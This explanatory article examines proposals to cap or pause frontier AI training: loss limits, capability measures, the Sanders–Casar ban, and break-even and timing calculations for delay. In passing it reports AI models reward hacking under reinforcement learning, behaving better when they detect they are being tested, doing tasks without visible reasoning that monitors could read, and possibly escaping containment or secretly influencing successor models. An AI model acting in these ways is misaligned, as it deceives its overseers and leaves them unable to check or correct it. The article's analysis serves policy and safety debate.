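| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the rule with a loss of 0.876. The reasoning model o3, with a loss of 0.902, would have been allowed even though it was the stronger model, scoring 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 as much reinforcement learning as o3, the result would probably have been stronger than either. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked that stronger model, even if GPT-4.5 itself was no threat. But o1 and o3 show that a lab can also gain more than 20 points with hardly any improvement in loss, so the limit would miss a lot of progress.

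Lower loss doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity will sometimes favour the less accurate of two models, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose one model's first choice is correct for nine tokens out of ten, with a probability of 55% each time, and another's is correct for eight, with a probability of 99%. If both give the correct token a probability of 40% when their first choice is wrong, the first model has a loss of 0.63 and the second only 0.19.

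Kaplan also worried that labs would game the measurement. Labs normally want their models to score well, but under a limit they would want the loss to look worse than it is. They could do this by changing how training ends, adding other training goals, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to make the finished product worse, and customers never see the loss, so a lab would lose almost nothing by the deception. To get a worse capability score, a lab would have to sell a weaker product or lie about it, and an auditor could detect that more easily.

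### The shift towards reinforcement learning

A limit that covered only pretraining would give labs a reason to start from a smaller model and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to seek a high score by any means.

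As evidence, he gave results from an automated check of four models that Anthropic put through this later training together. Their misalignment scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest model), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (the largest). The results suggest that a stronger base makes a model easier to align, but Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better only for that reason.

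Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepted this but expected monitoring models to improve as well. He thought it would be riskier to limit pretraining while reinforcement learning continued without limits. Only four models from one company support that judgment, and the labs would need to test it before designing a limit around it.

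*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train. Anthropic could do the same during its own six-week delay, and could also give existing models more reinforcement learning.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what finished models can do. 机器之心 lists capability scores such as the Epoch index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI speeds up AI research and how much people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would check unreleased models, since those are most likely to accelerate the next round of research. Kaplan also supported waiting periods like the one Amodei had announced a few days earlier. Anthropic planned to share data with OpenAI.

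Several measures together are harder to game than one, because a lab that hides an improvement in its model's loss would still have to explain a jump in capability. But labs would also have more to argue about. If a model's loss is still above the minimum allowed but its capability score is too high, someone has to decide which measure counts. The capability scores will also become less reliable as models become too capable for the benchmarks, which is one of the problems Pachocki hoped to avoid.

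A firm rule would need numbers, such as a limit on loss at one lab and a matching limit at the others, and a way to convert between them. It would also need a monitoring milestone that outsiders could verify. By 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun publishing some of the data needed to choose those numbers but had not adopted a common limit.

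## The arguments for and against slowing down

The shared limits that Pachocki and Kaplan discussed would let the labs keep training new models. But some campaigners and members of Congress want development of the most capable systems to stop, either for a set time or until someone can show that it is safe.

### What the outside proposals would stop

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the stop |
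|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Time, after at least six months |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 (pause) | Development of advanced AI | A working federal agency with rules and a process for reviewing models |
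| Sanders–Casar bill (ban) | Development and use of superintelligence | Nothing |

The 2023 letter called for a pause by every major developer that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. The labs would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. No frontier lab announced such a pause. Musk signed the letter, although he had registered a new AI company, X.AI, about two weeks before it appeared.

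More than 50,000 people signed the 2025 statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. In a poll published with it, about two-thirds of American adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until someone proves it safe and controllable. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no details of how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

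A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed some details in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Act defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Many researchers would use the term AGI for AI that merely matches people, so the permanent ban would cover less capable AI than its name suggests. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

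The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but if the list is read strictly, the bill could take many current models off the market.

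*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. It has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The case for slowing

The case for slowing development rests on four premises:

- Safety research takes time, and researchers have to do much of it on models that already exist.
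- If a powerful system causes a disaster, most of its victims will have had no say in building it.
- Some mistakes, above all human extinction, are irreversible.
- Slowing down would give researchers useful time without creating a greater danger elsewhere.

If all four are true, labs should slow down for as long as the reduction in risk outweighs the benefits they postpone.

In September, Amodei argued that researchers need time because today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. But time only helps if the labs use it for safety rather than to find better ways to train models.

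Most of the leading labs are in the United States, but about 96% of the world's people live elsewhere and cannot vote for the politicians who regulate those labs. Casar made a similar point about voluntary commitments, which let companies choose how much risk to take with other people's lives. But people who die waiting for a treatment that AI could have provided did not consent to the delay either. The lack of consent is therefore a better argument for letting the public decide the pace of AI development than for any particular pace.

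Irreversibility is a reason to wait, because a government can lift an unnecessary pause but nobody can undo extinction. However, deaths during a delay are also permanent, so the number of deaths matters as well.

### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a share *f* of those deaths, and a slowdown pushes every advance back by a year. The delay then costs *f* × 60 million lives. If it also lowers the chance of extinction by *d*, it saves an average of *d* × 8.2 billion lives, because everyone alive is at risk. Delay saves lives on balance when

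*d* × 8.2 billion > *f* × 60 million, which gives *d* > 0.73% × *f*.

If AI could prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. A year of safety work that cut the risk from 10% to 9.5% would save 41 million lives on average, but 30 million people whom AI could have saved would die during that year.

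A slowdown would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only half a point to be justified, but nobody can measure so small a change, so the decision depends on judgement. A slowdown could even raise the risk if it let a careless developer take the lead. It would then lose lives through both the delay itself and the added risk of extinction.

The share *f* should include only deaths that current models can't help prevent. Doctors and drug developers could go on using those models during a slowdown, and businesses could go on finding uses for them, so society would not lose all of AI's medical and economic benefits. The calculation also leaves out several things:

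- People not yet born. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, which strongly favours delay if those people count.
- The years each person loses. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children. This favours delay unless AI can make old people young again.
- Disasters that kill many people but not everyone, which a delay might also prevent.
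- Pandemics, wars and other dangers that continue during the delay and that better AI might reduce.
- Illness and poverty that don't end in death.

### Bostrom's work on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts years of life instead of deaths, and considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that if it works, medicine will keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds and they will live another 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

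This figure depends on AI ending ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader predicted that people would quote the calculation to support speeding up, although it leaves out most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he did not consider this way of valuing lives the whole truth, but thought it worth working out as part of a wider view.

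The practical choice is how long to wait, since few people propose never building superintelligence at all. Bostrom's basic timing model starts when someone could launch it. The risk of disaster begins at *p* and falls steadily at rate *r* as safety research advances, while people die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

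or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

The answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, a rate of only 0.73%, because most people are not yet old. The actual rate is more accurate for a wait of a few years. The table applies his formula with each rate, assuming that safety research cuts the risk by 20% a year.

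| Risk at the start | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.73% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are slightly too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. At a 10% risk, which some lab leaders accept as realistic, using the more accurate death rate still lengthens the wait from weeks to years. Slower safety progress or a much better life after the launch would also change these figures.

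In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström read Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's numbers support that reading more than the formula does.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. The executives who decide when to launch may therefore be willing to take risks that are too high for everyone else, even if they expect to share the consequences.

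### Whether less careful developers would catch up

One argument against slowing down is that developers elsewhere might take the place of the leading American labs. The best models with downloadable weights come from China, so such models are a useful test of this argument.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far downloadable models trail closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December, the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

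The gap between open-weight and frontier models is wider in hacking, where a careless release could do the most immediate damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

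These figures may understate the lead. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The American labs also have stronger models they haven't released, although Chinese labs may too.

If the leading labs slow down and their rivals don't, the most time they can gain for safety work before the rivals catch up is the length of their lead. Suppose the American labs are three months ahead and slow to half speed. Their rivals draw level after six months, during which the American labs have made three months' worth of progress, so they have gained three months. If they stopped completely, the rivals would draw level after three months, and the gain would be the same.

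The catching-up argument is therefore strong against a long slowdown by American labs alone. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but the labs' present lead is about three months overall and six or seven months in hacking. The argument is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks or an agreement that includes China.

The calculation also assumes that the followers would keep their speed if the leaders slowed down. They would probably slow down too, because copying a method that someone else has shown to work is easier than finding a new one. Followers can also train their models on the leaders' answers, and would have less to learn from if the leaders released fewer new models.

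News reports have sometimes exaggerated how quickly the gap is closing. In April, US government testers estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten one of Anthropic's leading models in a ranking of text answers. But Raschka found that Kimi K3 was still 95 days behind on the broader index when its weights came out.

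The danger of a rival lab catching up depends on how careful that lab is. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, which limits the harm it can do.

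Moonshot took more care with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. But people who download the model can train it further, so they may be able to restore the ability.

An agreement with China would remove much of the problem. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, the philosopher argued that such an agreement is more likely than people assume. If AI improves gradually, he said, its existing abilities will make the threat obvious, so governments won't be negotiating over an abstract danger, as sceptics imagine. He thought a quick agreement on recursive self-improvement might be harder to reach. His argument depends on gradual progress, because governments might get no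 clear warning if AI suddenly became much more capable.

### Whether limits would work

Chips and training methods would keep improving during a pause in training. Bostrom warns that AI could advance explosively once the pause ended, before society had learned to live with weaker systems. For example, if these improvements gave a lab four times as much effective computing power after a year's pause, the lab could make the whole jump in a single training run and skip the models in between.

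A government could prevent this by raising the limit in steps. It could let labs double their effective computing, require tests, and only then allow a second doubling. Pacing also creates less of a backlog than a full stop, because labs keep building the intermediate models. Neither solution works if a company can ignore the new limit, so the end of a pause would need as much supervision as the pause itself.

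A slowdown is hard to verify because a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. A complete shutdown would be easier to check than a slower pace. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. But idling the centres would interrupt useful services, and inspectors would miss research on a few hidden chips.

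Negotiators can design agreements around what each side can see. Ord gave Wiblin (2026) the arms-control example of one side cutting its weapons in half with a huge circular saw while the other side watched from spy planes. AI has no exact equivalent, because people can copy a model's weights before destroying the originals. Governments could more easily inspect chips, which are physical objects and hard to make.

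Limits might also protect the leading companies. Small firms struggle to pay for audits, and officials who approve every advanced model could favour firms they know. The Sanders and Casar bill would give one new department the power to approve these models. A government exemption for national security could be worse, because it would let development of the most powerful systems continue in secret military projects.

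Supporters of slowing down reply that an unrestricted race could concentrate power even more. Ord points out that while progress is steady, a lab one year behind usually stays about one year behind. If the leader's AI starts improving itself quickly, that gap could grow to the equivalent of many years of ordinary progress, unless a limit on the most capable models holds the leader back. To protect competition, lawmakers would also need to publish clear approval criteria and make military laboratories follow the same safety rules.

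### Whether to slow release or training

Many arguments about slowing AI hold for either deployment or development, but not both, because a lab can still use a model that it withholds from customers.

| Concern | Effect of delaying release | Effect of delaying training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs time | More time to test this model, but work on the next one continues | More time before a stronger model exists |
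| Customers could misuse a model | Prevents it until release | Does nothing about models already on sale |
| An accident could begin inside a lab | Little protection | Postpones accidents involving stronger models |
| Patients and businesses lose benefits | They lose them at once | They lose them only when the next model would have arrived |
| Rivals could catch up | They may gain customers | They may also gain the lead in capability |

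People who want labs to keep releasing models often argue that public use reveals faults that tests miss. That is a good reason to release a finished model eventually, but it does not require labs to build the next one quickly. Slower development would give them longer to learn from each model already in use.

Bostrom gives a different reason to keep developing AI. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have a finished AGI to study, because they can test the actual system and use its abilities in their work. He therefore recommends, under the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

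Researchers would probably learn more per month from a pause at that point than from one today, but it could come too late. Bostrom's plan requires a lab to contain the finished system while researchers study it, and OpenAI failed to contain much weaker models in the Hugging Face incident. If AGI could escape in the same way, or secretly influence its successors, the dangerous period would begin before deployment. Under Amodei's plan to slow down earlier, researchers would study weaker models but have more time to improve containment before they needed it.

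A lab would also need a large enough lead to pause at the end. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. With today's gaps between labs, such a pause would end within months, and a race to reach AGI quickly could leave the winner with no lead.

Sanders and Casar would require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before deploying it, Roll Call reported. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would directly restrict how labs use their own models, but lawmakers would first have to decide which uses count as recursive self-improvement. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would stop much of the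 company's current work.
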